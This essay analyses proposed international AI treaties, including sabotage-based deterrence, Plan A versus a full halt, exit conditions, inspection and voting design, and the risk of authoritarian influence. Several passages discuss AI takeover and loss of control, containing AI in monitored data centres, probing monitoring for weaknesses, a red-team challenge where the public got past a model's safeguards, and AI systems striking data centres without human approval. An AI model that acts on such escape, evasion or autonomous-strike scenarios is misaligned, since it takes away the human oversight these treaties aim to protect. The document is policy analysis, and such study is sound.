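In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival win the race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They write that a government would feel threatened by a rival's superintelligence either way, because the rival might dominate the world if it controlled the system, and everyone might die if it didn't. The government would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded.

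A rival might begin by spying and covertly trying to spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. If each side expects this, neither gains by trying to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the world. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their AI work to avoid attacking by mistake.

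The threat of sabotage is hard to combine with the entente. It works as a deterrent only if China can disable American projects, and in that case the United States can't turn its lead into dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that the lead wouldn't bring dominance, and warn that an American crash programme to build superintelligence could provoke sabotage.

The threat depends on seeing a dangerous project in time, and a training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for a slightly better chatbot. The sabotage also has to work. It might work early in the project, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are easy to find and hard to move. But developers can store copies of a finished model in many places, so bombing one data centre would not destroy them all.

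Attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Such attacks can delay a programme, but they may also lead the target to continue its work in secret.

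It could also start a war. The research group LawAI notes that experts strongly disagree about whether a trailing country could disable the leader's AI by force without a full-scale conflict. A government might feel particular pressure to attack early if it feared that its rival's next system would be good enough at cybersecurity to block any later attempt. Supporters of deterrence can answer that a threatened attack need not be certain to succeed, because a government may hold back from a huge investment if there is a fair chance that someone will wreck it. That argument is reasonable when a crash programme is open, but much weaker when it is secret.

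### When a lead helps a treaty, and when it gets in the way

These strategies can sometimes be combined with an agreement. A lead can improve the terms Washington gets because it would lose less if negotiations failed, as in the bargaining example above. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, supports using a lead this way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which summarises its proposals, recommends extending the lead to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage. The full report also recommends that American officials use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

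The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* similarly urged officials to raise slower development in the September dialogue. It suggested starting by agreeing on how to define urgent safety concerns and by sharing research. If evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI learn to detect violations of company agreements, governments could later adapt the evaluators' methods for a treaty, although Chinese officials would still have to let someone try them in China.

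Deterrence could also support a treaty. A threat to sabotage dangerous projects is less likely to cause a war if both governments have agreed on which projects are dangerous and have some way to inspect them. Without an agreement, each government would have to guess what the other would tolerate. MIRI's draft and Plan A both rely on such threats for part of their enforcement.

Of the ways to stay ahead, export controls are the most likely to obstruct a treaty. They help preserve the American advantage in compute, but Chinese officials ask Washington to remove them more consistently than anything else. An American government that refuses to discuss them cannot offer its most valuable concession. According to Stan, China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, although the essay was one executive's opinion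 and not American policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

Xiang's complaint has some merit, but one can support export controls without treating every Chinese interest as a threat. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about the controls but criticises his aggressively adversarial framing. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may not always refuse to slow down. Singer thinks its position could change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If it does, how American officials have talked about China until then might affect whether Beijing believes an offer to slow down together.

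The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the related objection that, if the risks are global, rules written only by democracies will leave out governments whose cooperation is needed. Excluding those governments also weakens the democracies' claim to be fair rule-makers. The paper recommends a UN process on verification. Russia's campaign for a UN cybercrime treaty showed that such a process can be slow and open to manipulation, but democracies could develop verification methods among themselves and still invite China to help test them.

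LawAI would go much further and have the United States and China jointly run the world's best AI laboratory, so that both got transformative AI at the same time. Neither would then need to fear that the other was about to win. But the United States would give up its lead entirely, and a misaligned system could be just as dangerous in a jointly run laboratory.

A lead is useful in negotiations only if officials are prepared to trade some of it. They might offer China more chips in monitored data centres in return for inspections and limits on training. Waiting for a larger lead may get them better terms, but it will leave less time to negotiate before AI systems become too dangerous for either side to control.

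## What happens if a treaty breaks down?

Even a treaty with good terms might not last. While its limits hold, factories may keep making chips, researchers may keep finding better algorithms, and countries that were behind get time to catch up. If the treaty then collapses, developers could use the added chips and better algorithms all at once. AI might then advance much faster than if nobody had signed, making the postponed race more dangerous.

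The researcher Tom Davidson makes this case against Plan A in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which Forethought published in July 2026. He isn't hostile to the plan. He thinks AI progress will have to slow down at some point, and he raised the problem when he commented on a draft of the plan.

### How a slowdown could speed up the race

Under Plan A, governments hold back AI software from about 2030 but let the world's stock of computing power grow. Davidson calculates that it would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040. He assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After n tenfold increases,

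speed-up = 5^n

This gives a 25-fold speed-up in 2033 and a roughly 600-fold speed-up in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the treaty would take about two weeks if the treaty collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

The result depends heavily on the assumption. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold would make the explosion about six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same figure applied to every tenfold increase, the explosion in 2040 would take two and a half days with a figure of 3.5 and two hours with a figure of 8. One reader objected that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so nobody could fit a year of progress into a day without avoiding nearly all such delays on the first attempt. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of one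 day, but even an explosion that took two months instead of a year would leave governments very little time to react.

Algorithms would accumulate too. Companies would have to publish the ones they discovered, and regulators would decide which were too dangerous to use. A government that broke the treaty could immediately start using all the forbidden ones. Meanwhile, more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this would also make the treaty more likely to collapse, because a government that suspected a rival of cheating would be tempted to break it first.

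How much this counts against a treaty depends on how dangerous the race already is. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse. Suppose the risk of extinction is r without a treaty, h if the treaty holds and c if it collapses, and that the chance of collapse is q. The treaty reduces the overall risk when

(1 − q) × h + q × c < r

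If r is 10%, h is 2% and q is 40%, the treaty is worth having as long as c is below 22%, which is more than double the original danger. If r is 50% and h is 10%, with q still at 40%, the treaty reduces the risk even if a collapse would certainly kill everyone. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the objection worries moderate pessimists more than extreme ones.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

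Plan A relies on what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If one government broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres, though it would then lose its own.

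Davidson doubts that this would happen quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors who need days to notice it will be too late. The cheating government could use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring and copy its best models to a safe place before the attack. It might also send troops to defend its data centres. A third strong competitor would complicate matters. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be near China, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

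He is most worried that a government would decide not to retaliate. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops either side from attacking first, but here it could protect the country that cheats. If the United States broke the deal, Chinese leaders would know that if they destroyed its data centres, they would lose their own. They would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the lost chips, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Both countries would keep some chips in storage, in proportions that match their positions before the deal, so retaliating would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

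Chinese leaders would therefore carry out the threat only if they were convinced that a fast explosion was too dangerous to join. American leaders would need the same conviction if China cheated, and it would have to last through changes of president and public opinion. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

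He suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin two economies, and governments that signed a treaty because they feared losing control of AI would probably hate the idea. Plan A predicts that the deal will become more stable as AI improves, especially if AI leads to reliable lie detection. Even if that is right, the added stability would come some years after the deal began.

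Davidson would prefer to stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly, so that anyone who broke the treaty would have less computing power to use. But a huge model can reason in text that people can read and monitor, while a smaller model of equal ability may need to reason in a numerical form that nobody can read. Secret projects can also obtain leaked algorithms more easily than chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start with the pause on new chips because it is easier to reverse. Governments can add data centres later, but they will be very reluctant to demolish existing ones.

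Thomas Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, responded to the criticism of Plan A the day after publication. He suggested developing a version that mainly limits compute, which he said would also be easier to enforce.

### Where a collapse would leave China

Before the deal in the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI computing power and China about 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, and Chinese companies can read everyone else's research. If the deal broke down then and nobody destroyed anything, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it does now, and Davidson thinks its industrial strength might make it dominant. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. If both sides carried out their threats, China would return to its old disadvantage in chips but keep what it had learned about algorithms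 and probably about making chips.

Despite this, Davidson thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the danger of Chinese domination. He would like a version that keeps more of the current American advantage, but that version might be impossible to negotiate. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms that would attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are also the ones Washington would be most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

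The objection is weaker against the halt that MIRI's researchers want, because banning research and controlling chip production would make it much harder for China to catch up.

### Do authoritarian governments leave treaties more easily?

In practice, an American president can abandon a treaty without winning a vote, just as an authoritarian leader can. In 2002 George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against long-range missiles since 1972. He did not ask Congress to approve the withdrawal, and said the treaty made it harder to protect Americans from attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states. The treaty had no end date, but as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* explains, it let either party leave if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests.

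North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and withdrew in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

Democracies may give more warning than authoritarian states before leaving a treaty. An American candidate who wanted to leave an AI treaty would probably campaign on it, while China's leaders could decide in private and prepare their developers before announcing anything. But elections also create regular opportunities to leave. A deal signed in 2029 and meant to last until 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Xi Jinping doesn't face competitive elections, but he would turn 87 in 2040, so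 China might well have a new leader by then. Negotiators should probably prepare for either side to leave.

### Writing the ending into the agreement

Governments could also end a treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines eight arms control and environmental agreements and finds that none specified what would show that the treaty was no longer needed. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with members that wanted to leave early.

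Finke considers a limit on training compute agreed by China and the members of NATO, who could not switch off each other's chips. He distinguishes conditions for relaxing the limit from conditions for ending the agreement. He judges each condition by how well it reflects the real danger, which he considers most important, then by how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. The table gives his ratings for the first three.

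| Condition | Reflects the real danger | Leaves governments free | Easy to verify | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | Low | High | Limits could outlast the danger |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Others may dispute the reasons |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Someone could stage an incident, and safe use of today's AI reveals little about stronger AI |
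| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | An essential member could block it |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Experts disagree about what would be enough |
| Conditions that the parties choose later | Not rated | High | Not rated | They may fail to agree |

Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to give harmful answers to ten test questions. None succeeded on all ten, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

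Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty suddenly obtained enough chips to compete. If no outsider could do that, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

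The plan would give everyone time to learn before committing to a permanent rule. But an extension requires agreement, so after five years a government that was less afraid of a race could demand concessions in return for two more years, as in the bargaining example above. The notice period would also restrain only a government that intended to leave openly. If Davidson's figures are even roughly right, a government that cheated on a treaty like Plan A could finish an intelligence explosion well within four months.

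### Slow progress or a full halt

Supporters of Plan A want AI to keep improving during the treaty because they doubt that the treaty will last. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander mentions New START, which has expired, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which "barely made it two years". One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 35% to 40% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 40% chance of lasting ten years in good condition and less than a 10% chance of lasting thirty. The thirty-year figure is probably too low, because treaties that survive their first years may become more stable. Still, a halt that needs decades to work would require the treaty to last longer than these estimates suggest is likely.

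Alexander also worries about the roughly 1.5% of chips that investigators might not find. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue in the meantime, and Alexander thinks advanced AI could help prevent them.

Suppose the deal collapsed after three years. The argument for Plan A is that increasingly capable AI systems would already have done a lot of alignment research by then. Under Plan S, which would halt all frontier AI progress for at least a few years, people would have gained the same three years but got much less work out of AI.

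This argument fails if the research is poor. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks the right answer would probably be to back away from modern methods of building AI, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

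Supporters of a halt also think it would be simpler to run. Governments would forbid new frontier models until there was a very strong consensus that they were safe. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep deciding how far to raise the limit, and a single bad decision could be fatal. The Plan A author concedes that the first phase of a halt would be harder to get wrong. If the treaty collapsed under Plan A, developers would also have systems much closer to superintelligence than if it collapsed during a halt.

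On the other hand, a halt would make secret projects more valuable. Under Plan A, legal developers would be far ahead of a hidden site with 100,000 chips. During a halt, the same site might eventually overtake everyone else. The pause sceptic antra, quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, predicts that governments could not enforce limits on training for more than three or four years, and that politics would make ending a pause virtually impossible. Both predictions could come true if the limits remained law but people widely ignored them, and neither plan would do well in that case.

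Much of this dispute is about how long governments can keep an agreement. The Plan A author thinks Plan S might be better if the risk of collapse were very low. Soares's doubts would remain, because they are about what AI systems can contribute to alignment research.

### How the two plans would end

Under Plan A, governments would gradually raise the limit until AI systems matched the best human experts, around the mid-2030s, then pause. Safety at this stage would depend mainly on keeping the systems in guarded data centres with slow outside connections, where people and other AI systems monitored them. Researchers would use them to work on alignment for about five years. According to *Introducing Plan A*, once people were very certain that the systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would hand them ultimate control of things like nuclear weapons. The American president and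 China's leader would still make everyday decisions, but if either ordered a missile launch for no reason, an AI system could refuse. In the scenario, superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander would be willing to wait until 2100 if the aligned systems thought they needed that long.

The handover might be very hard to undo. The deal could also have weakened over the decade before the handover, and governments that feared its collapse would be under pressure to declare the systems aligned too soon.

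Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their halt, including a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and the monitored global project mentioned earlier. The AI Futures Project lists other conditions that a version of Plan S might use, such as reliable lie detectors, enhanced human intelligence, or "uploads", which are working copies of human minds on computers. Some of these might take decades, and nobody knows whether uploads are possible.

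In online discussions of the two plans, critics have said that MIRI's draft has no real exit plan. One defender replied that the treaty's governing body could decide whether to approve new systems once developers presented convincing evidence of safety, and that people would know much more by then than treaty drafters do today. A supporter of Plan A answered that approving new systems would return the world to something like Plan A, and that MIRI's treaty would have slowed safety research on existing kinds of AI in the meantime. The defender accepted that the plans were similar once governments had control of the race, and said the main difference was what governments should aim for next.

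## Can a treaty be designed to limit authoritarian influence?

Drafters can use a treaty's rules on voting, inspections and withdrawal to limit what China or another authoritarian state could do as a member, but most of these rules would usually limit the United States too. The hardest choice is about membership. If the United States and China run a treaty together, a bloc of UN members can't outvote the democracies, but China can block decisions. If democracies run it alone, China can't block decisions but also has no obligations under the treaty.

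### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would set policy, approve inspections of suspicious sites, and oversee a permanent staff called the Coalition Technical Body. Both members would have to agree to any new measure, and each could veto the staff's decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join later, though MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just these two.

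Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote. The council might invite some of them to its debates, and every three years it would hold a conference for all members. But an amendment would take effect once the United States and China agreed, even if every other member objected. This would remove the danger of bloc voting, since the other members would have no votes to buy. Japan, Germany and India, however, would have to follow rules they could only comment on.

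Taiwan would have even less say, although it makes most of the world's AI chips. China would almost certainly refuse to let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it lets international inspectors in through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

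The American veto would offer protection because China couldn't loosen the limits or add rules about political content without American consent. China's own veto is most dangerous when the treaty requires action. For example, the compute limit has to fall as algorithms improve. The head of the technical staff could lower it immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both council members approved it. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, after two years without an update a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a system that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 needed. The draft's research ban should slow these efficiency gains, but a government that wanted weaker limits might only have to keep refusing to update them.

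The council would also have to approve every challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. The draft makes no exception for a council member whose own site is under suspicion, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it. If an AI treaty with two council members copied this rule, neither could block an inspection alone. American companies would then have to admit inspectors at China's request, and some requests might be attempts to spy. The draft's cap of 20 challenge inspections per country each year would at least limit the disruption.

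Even if the council deadlocked, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes. The council would review the action only afterwards. China's veto could stop an official inspection but not an American response. But China would have the same right to act, and either government would be most tempted to use it when they disagreed about the facts. The draft forbids using such action as a pretext to seize territory, but under the consensus rule a council member could probably block any finding against itself.

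### Larger councils and coalitions

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same limits on training but no national veto over most decisions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China would have permanent seats on its fifteen-member council, and a conference in which every country had one vote would elect the other ten members. A majority of the council could order an inspection or change a compute limit, so China couldn't veto inspections of its own sites.

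If all fifteen members voted, China and Russia would need six of the ten elected members to win, while the United States, Britain and France would need five. The elected members would so decide most disputes between the two sides, and both sides would have reason to court them with aid and investment. The council could also order an inspection of an American company over American objections, and the Senate might dislike that at least as much as a Chinese veto.

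*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a treaty that any state could join, leaving the design of an enforcement agency to later talks. Governments could sign sooner, but they would have to negotiate the agency's votes, staff and powers after committing themselves. Members would report suspected attempts to build highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia each have a veto. For anyone worried about authoritarian influence, the proposal has the main drawbacks of both a universal treaty and a small council.

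Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) suggests dividing the work among several bodies. A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. The system might also include a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. A government that dominated one of these bodies would gain less than one that dominated a single powerful agency. But framework conventions start with general duties and leave the details to later protocols, so governments would have more rounds of negotiation to influence and more senior posts to compete for.

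PauseAI has changed its proposal over time. PauseAI (2024) proposed that every UN member sign a treaty and that an international agency approve large training runs and deployments. PauseAI (2025) called for a treaty-making process that involved the United States and China but was "impervious to vetoes by any single country". PauseAI (2026) would let a "sufficiently large coalition of opposing countries" veto the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one.

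Much depends on how many countries a veto requires. If it required a third of the UN's 193 members, or 65 countries, the 79 that voted for Russia's cybercrime resolution in 2019 would have had enough votes, but the 60 that voted against it would not. If it required half the members, neither group would have had enough on its own.

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the main decisions in their conditional treaty to AI safety institutes instead of diplomats. The institutes would set the compute threshold and judge the models, and governments would have to enforce any pause. Technical staff may be harder to lobby than delegates. But Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how the institutes would settle a disagreement, and an institute in China would answer to the Chinese government. China had no official national institute in early 2025, though researchers had identified five organisations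 that did similar work between them.

Each institute might be able to run the most thorough tests only on its own country's models, because foreign staff would lack security clearance. Chinese officials would then have little power over American models, but everyone else would have to accept China's word about Chinese ones. Americans could have a similar problem with their own institute if a president who disliked regulation told it to approve everything.

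| Proposal | Who makes the main decisions | Could China block them alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Yes |
| *Tentative Draft* | A council of fifteen, mostly by majority | No, except for amendments |
| Miotti | An agency that members would design later, with suspected cases going to the UN Security Council | Yes, in the Security Council |
| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI safety institutes | Unclear |
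| PauseAI (2026) | An international agency, with a coalition veto over deployment | No, it would need enough allies |

### Limits on computing or rules about values

The coalition veto that PauseAI proposes would cover the instructions and values that developers give a superhuman system. This responds to a reasonable fear, since such a system might advise governments and write much of what people read, and few people outside China would want one that promoted the Communist Party. Democracies could block it if they had enough votes, but authoritarian governments could equally block a system that answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

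Neither side could choose the system's values alone, but developers who had spent billions on it would face pressure to remove whatever the objectors disliked. The compromise might be a system that avoided politics altogether, which would suit censors better than people who oppose censorship.

A limit on training compute gives governments much less to bargain over. Scher and colleagues' draft has no rules about which opinions a model may express. Miotti's proposal would also let each government regulate AI more strictly at home, so China could keep censoring its own chatbots without needing other countries to adopt its rules.

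Even a narrow treaty can contain loose wording. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical staff could pause a training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A Chinese official might find it worrisome that a model criticised the government. Drafters could replace the phrase with a list of dangers, such as helping to design biological weapons or evading monitoring, but a list would leave out any danger nobody had predicted. Scher and colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may need narrowing to clearly exclude things like spellcheckers.

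### Who does the checking

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check each other with their own intelligence agencies rather than rely on an international inspectorate. The treaty's technical staff would pass both governments everything they learned. If a Chinese official on the staff concealed a violation, American analysts might still discover it. But information about data centres in other countries, such as Britain or Japan, would also go to Beijing, and the owners would have to hope that Chinese intelligence used it only to enforce the treaty.

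Under the *Tentative Draft*, a central agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. This would protect trade secrets better, but governments would have to trust the agency's staff to be honest and competent. Governments would still use their own satellites and spies, and the agency would depend heavily on what they chose to share.

Inspectors could also decide whether some training runs go ahead. Scher and colleagues' draft would require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would be hard to deceive or bribe two inspectors from rival governments at once. But sixteen H100 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP within two weeks, so a Canadian university might need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly modest model.

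In the *Tentative Draft*, the agency would have 30 days to respond to a proposed run, and silence would count as approval. An official could not obstruct a project just by ignoring it. But the agency could extend the deadline, and if it was short of staff, it might let a dangerous run through by accident.

### Chips as a reward

Both drafts would deny non-members the chips and chipmaking equipment that could lead to superintelligence. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the agency would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. It would be more careful with chipmaking equipment, considering how likely the buyer was to divert it or leave the treaty. These restrictions would give the Gulf states a strong reason to join, because they need foreign chips for their data centres. The restrictions would also pressure China, though less as Chinese chipmakers improved.

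Beijing already objects to American export controls and might see these rules as the same policy under another name. Unlike under the export controls, though, China could get access by joining and complying. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify that a country met safety standards. Certified countries would restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The penalty would depend on a government's conduct instead of its political system, which might make it easier for an autocracy to accept. But the certifiers would have enormous economic power, and every major government would want influence over them.

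Rewards are also hard to take back. If China received a million chips for signing and then broke the treaty, it would still have them. American officials could release the chips in batches after successful inspections and insist that the chips stay in monitored facilities. Chinese officials would want some protection too, since a future American president might stop deliveries after China had opened its data centres to inspectors.

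### Changing the terms and leaving

A veto over amendments protects whatever is already in the text. If American negotiators accepted a harmful clause, China could block its removal indefinitely. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no expiry date, so the United States would have to persuade China to change the clause, put up with it, or leave. The *Tentative Draft* is even harder to amend, because any member could block a change to the main text by objecting. An expiry date would let democracies drop bad terms, but it would also let China demand new concessions in return for renewing the agreement.

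Leaving Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would be slow and expensive. Like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it would let a member withdraw over "extraordinary events", but the member would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, the departing country would have to move its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to places the agreement's council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face sanctions or military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

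These rules address the fear that China would use the treaty to catch up and then leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rules go beyond what is common in earlier treaties, and that barriers to withdrawal are difficult to enforce. A Chinese government that had decided to race would have little reason to ship its best chips abroad first. An American government might feel more bound by the text, particularly if Congress had written the obligation into law, so the rules could restrain the United States more than China. American opponents of the treaty could also tell the Senate that the country would have to dismantle much of its AI industry to leave.

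Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that would work even if the government leaving the treaty did not cooperate. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or make new chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries. They could also put important data centres in third countries, as in Plan A. Any of these would make a sudden Chinese exit less dangerous, but China could threaten to shut down American chips during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan.

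### Starting with a club

A club of democracies would avoid a Chinese veto at the start. The United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others could agree on limits, practise inspections on each other, and set the terms on which new members could join. But they couldn't safely slow down for much longer than their lead over China, which the estimates above put at six or seven months. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* describes the more thoughtful proposals for a pause as a conditional slowdown, verified among the few actors able to build the most capable systems. China is one of those actors, so a club that could enforce such a slowdown would have to be small but couldn't consist only of democracies.

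The club could offer China membership on conditions. China might have to declare its data centres and accept a year of inspections before it received more chips, and wait longer for a vote. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons could join if they promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections, and in return they could share in civilian nuclear technology. However, the treaty's founders were not all democracies, as the Soviet Union led the negotiations with the United States. The treaty took effect in 1970 without China or France.

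By most standards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. China joined in 1992 and accepted a text that others had written. But it did not have to give up any weapons, because the treaty recognised the five countries that had tested one before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. China had also done some damage before it joined. American officials concluded in 1983 that it had helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

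An AI club would probably have to do better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has so far survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The club also couldn't wait 22 years for China to join, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. If it had to recruit China within months, Chinese negotiators would know this and could demand changes to the text. The club's members would still benefit from having written the first draft and tested the inspections, but they would be in a much weaker position than the nuclear treaty's founders.

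Democracies could instead prepare together while the United States and China negotiate. The path MIRI describes begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other of major training runs, and later test ways to verify limits while they negotiated a binding agreement. Allied governments could take part in the tests and tell Washington in advance which terms they would refuse to join.

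They could also ask for seats on the council. Under a consensus rule, every new member would get a veto. If each member independently had a one in ten chance of blocking a necessary change, a council of two would approve it 81% of the time and a council of five only 59%. Majority voting would remove the vetoes, and China would need two allies on a council of five to get its way. But the United States could be outvoted too, and neither government is likely to let other countries decide how it may develop AI.

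## When is a flawed treaty better than none?

No voting rule or inspection scheme will make an AI treaty safe from authoritarian influence, so governments have to compare a flawed treaty with the world they would get without one. For people who fear both loss of control and authoritarian lock-in, a treaty is worth having if it reduces the harm from the first by more than it adds to the harm from the second. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and at most one of them happens, this means

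fall in the chance of loss of control > rise in the chance of lock-in

Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 20% to 10%, but its enforcement powers and concessions to China raise the chance of lock-in from 5% to 12%. The chance of one disaster or the other falls from 25% to 22%, so the treaty helps.

Now suppose AI is less dangerous, and a treaty cuts the chance of losing control only from 5% to 3%. If it adds the same seven points of lock-in risk, the total risk rises from 10% to 15%, and the world is better off without the treaty. So two people who agree on how a treaty would affect freedom can still disagree about signing it if only one of them expects alignment to be hard.

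### Changing the assumptions

Few people think the two outcomes are exactly as bad as each other. If lock-in is w times as bad as loss of control, the condition becomes

fall in the chance of loss of control > w × rise in the chance of lock-in

The first treaty passes this test if w is below about 1.4 (10 ÷ 7), and the second only if w is below about 0.3. Someone who thought lock-in was half as bad as losing control (w = 0.5) would therefore accept only the first treaty, while someone who thought it was twice as bad (w = 2) would reject both.

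The treaty might also collapse. If that only brought back the old risks, even a small chance of success would be worth something. But a collapse could start a faster race in which China was stronger than before. If that race carried a 25% chance of losing control and an 8% chance of lock-in, the first treaty would need about a 73% chance of holding to be worth signing. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors see roughly a 48% chance of their deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. With a 52% chance of holding, the first treaty would raise the total risk from 25% without a treaty to about 27%.

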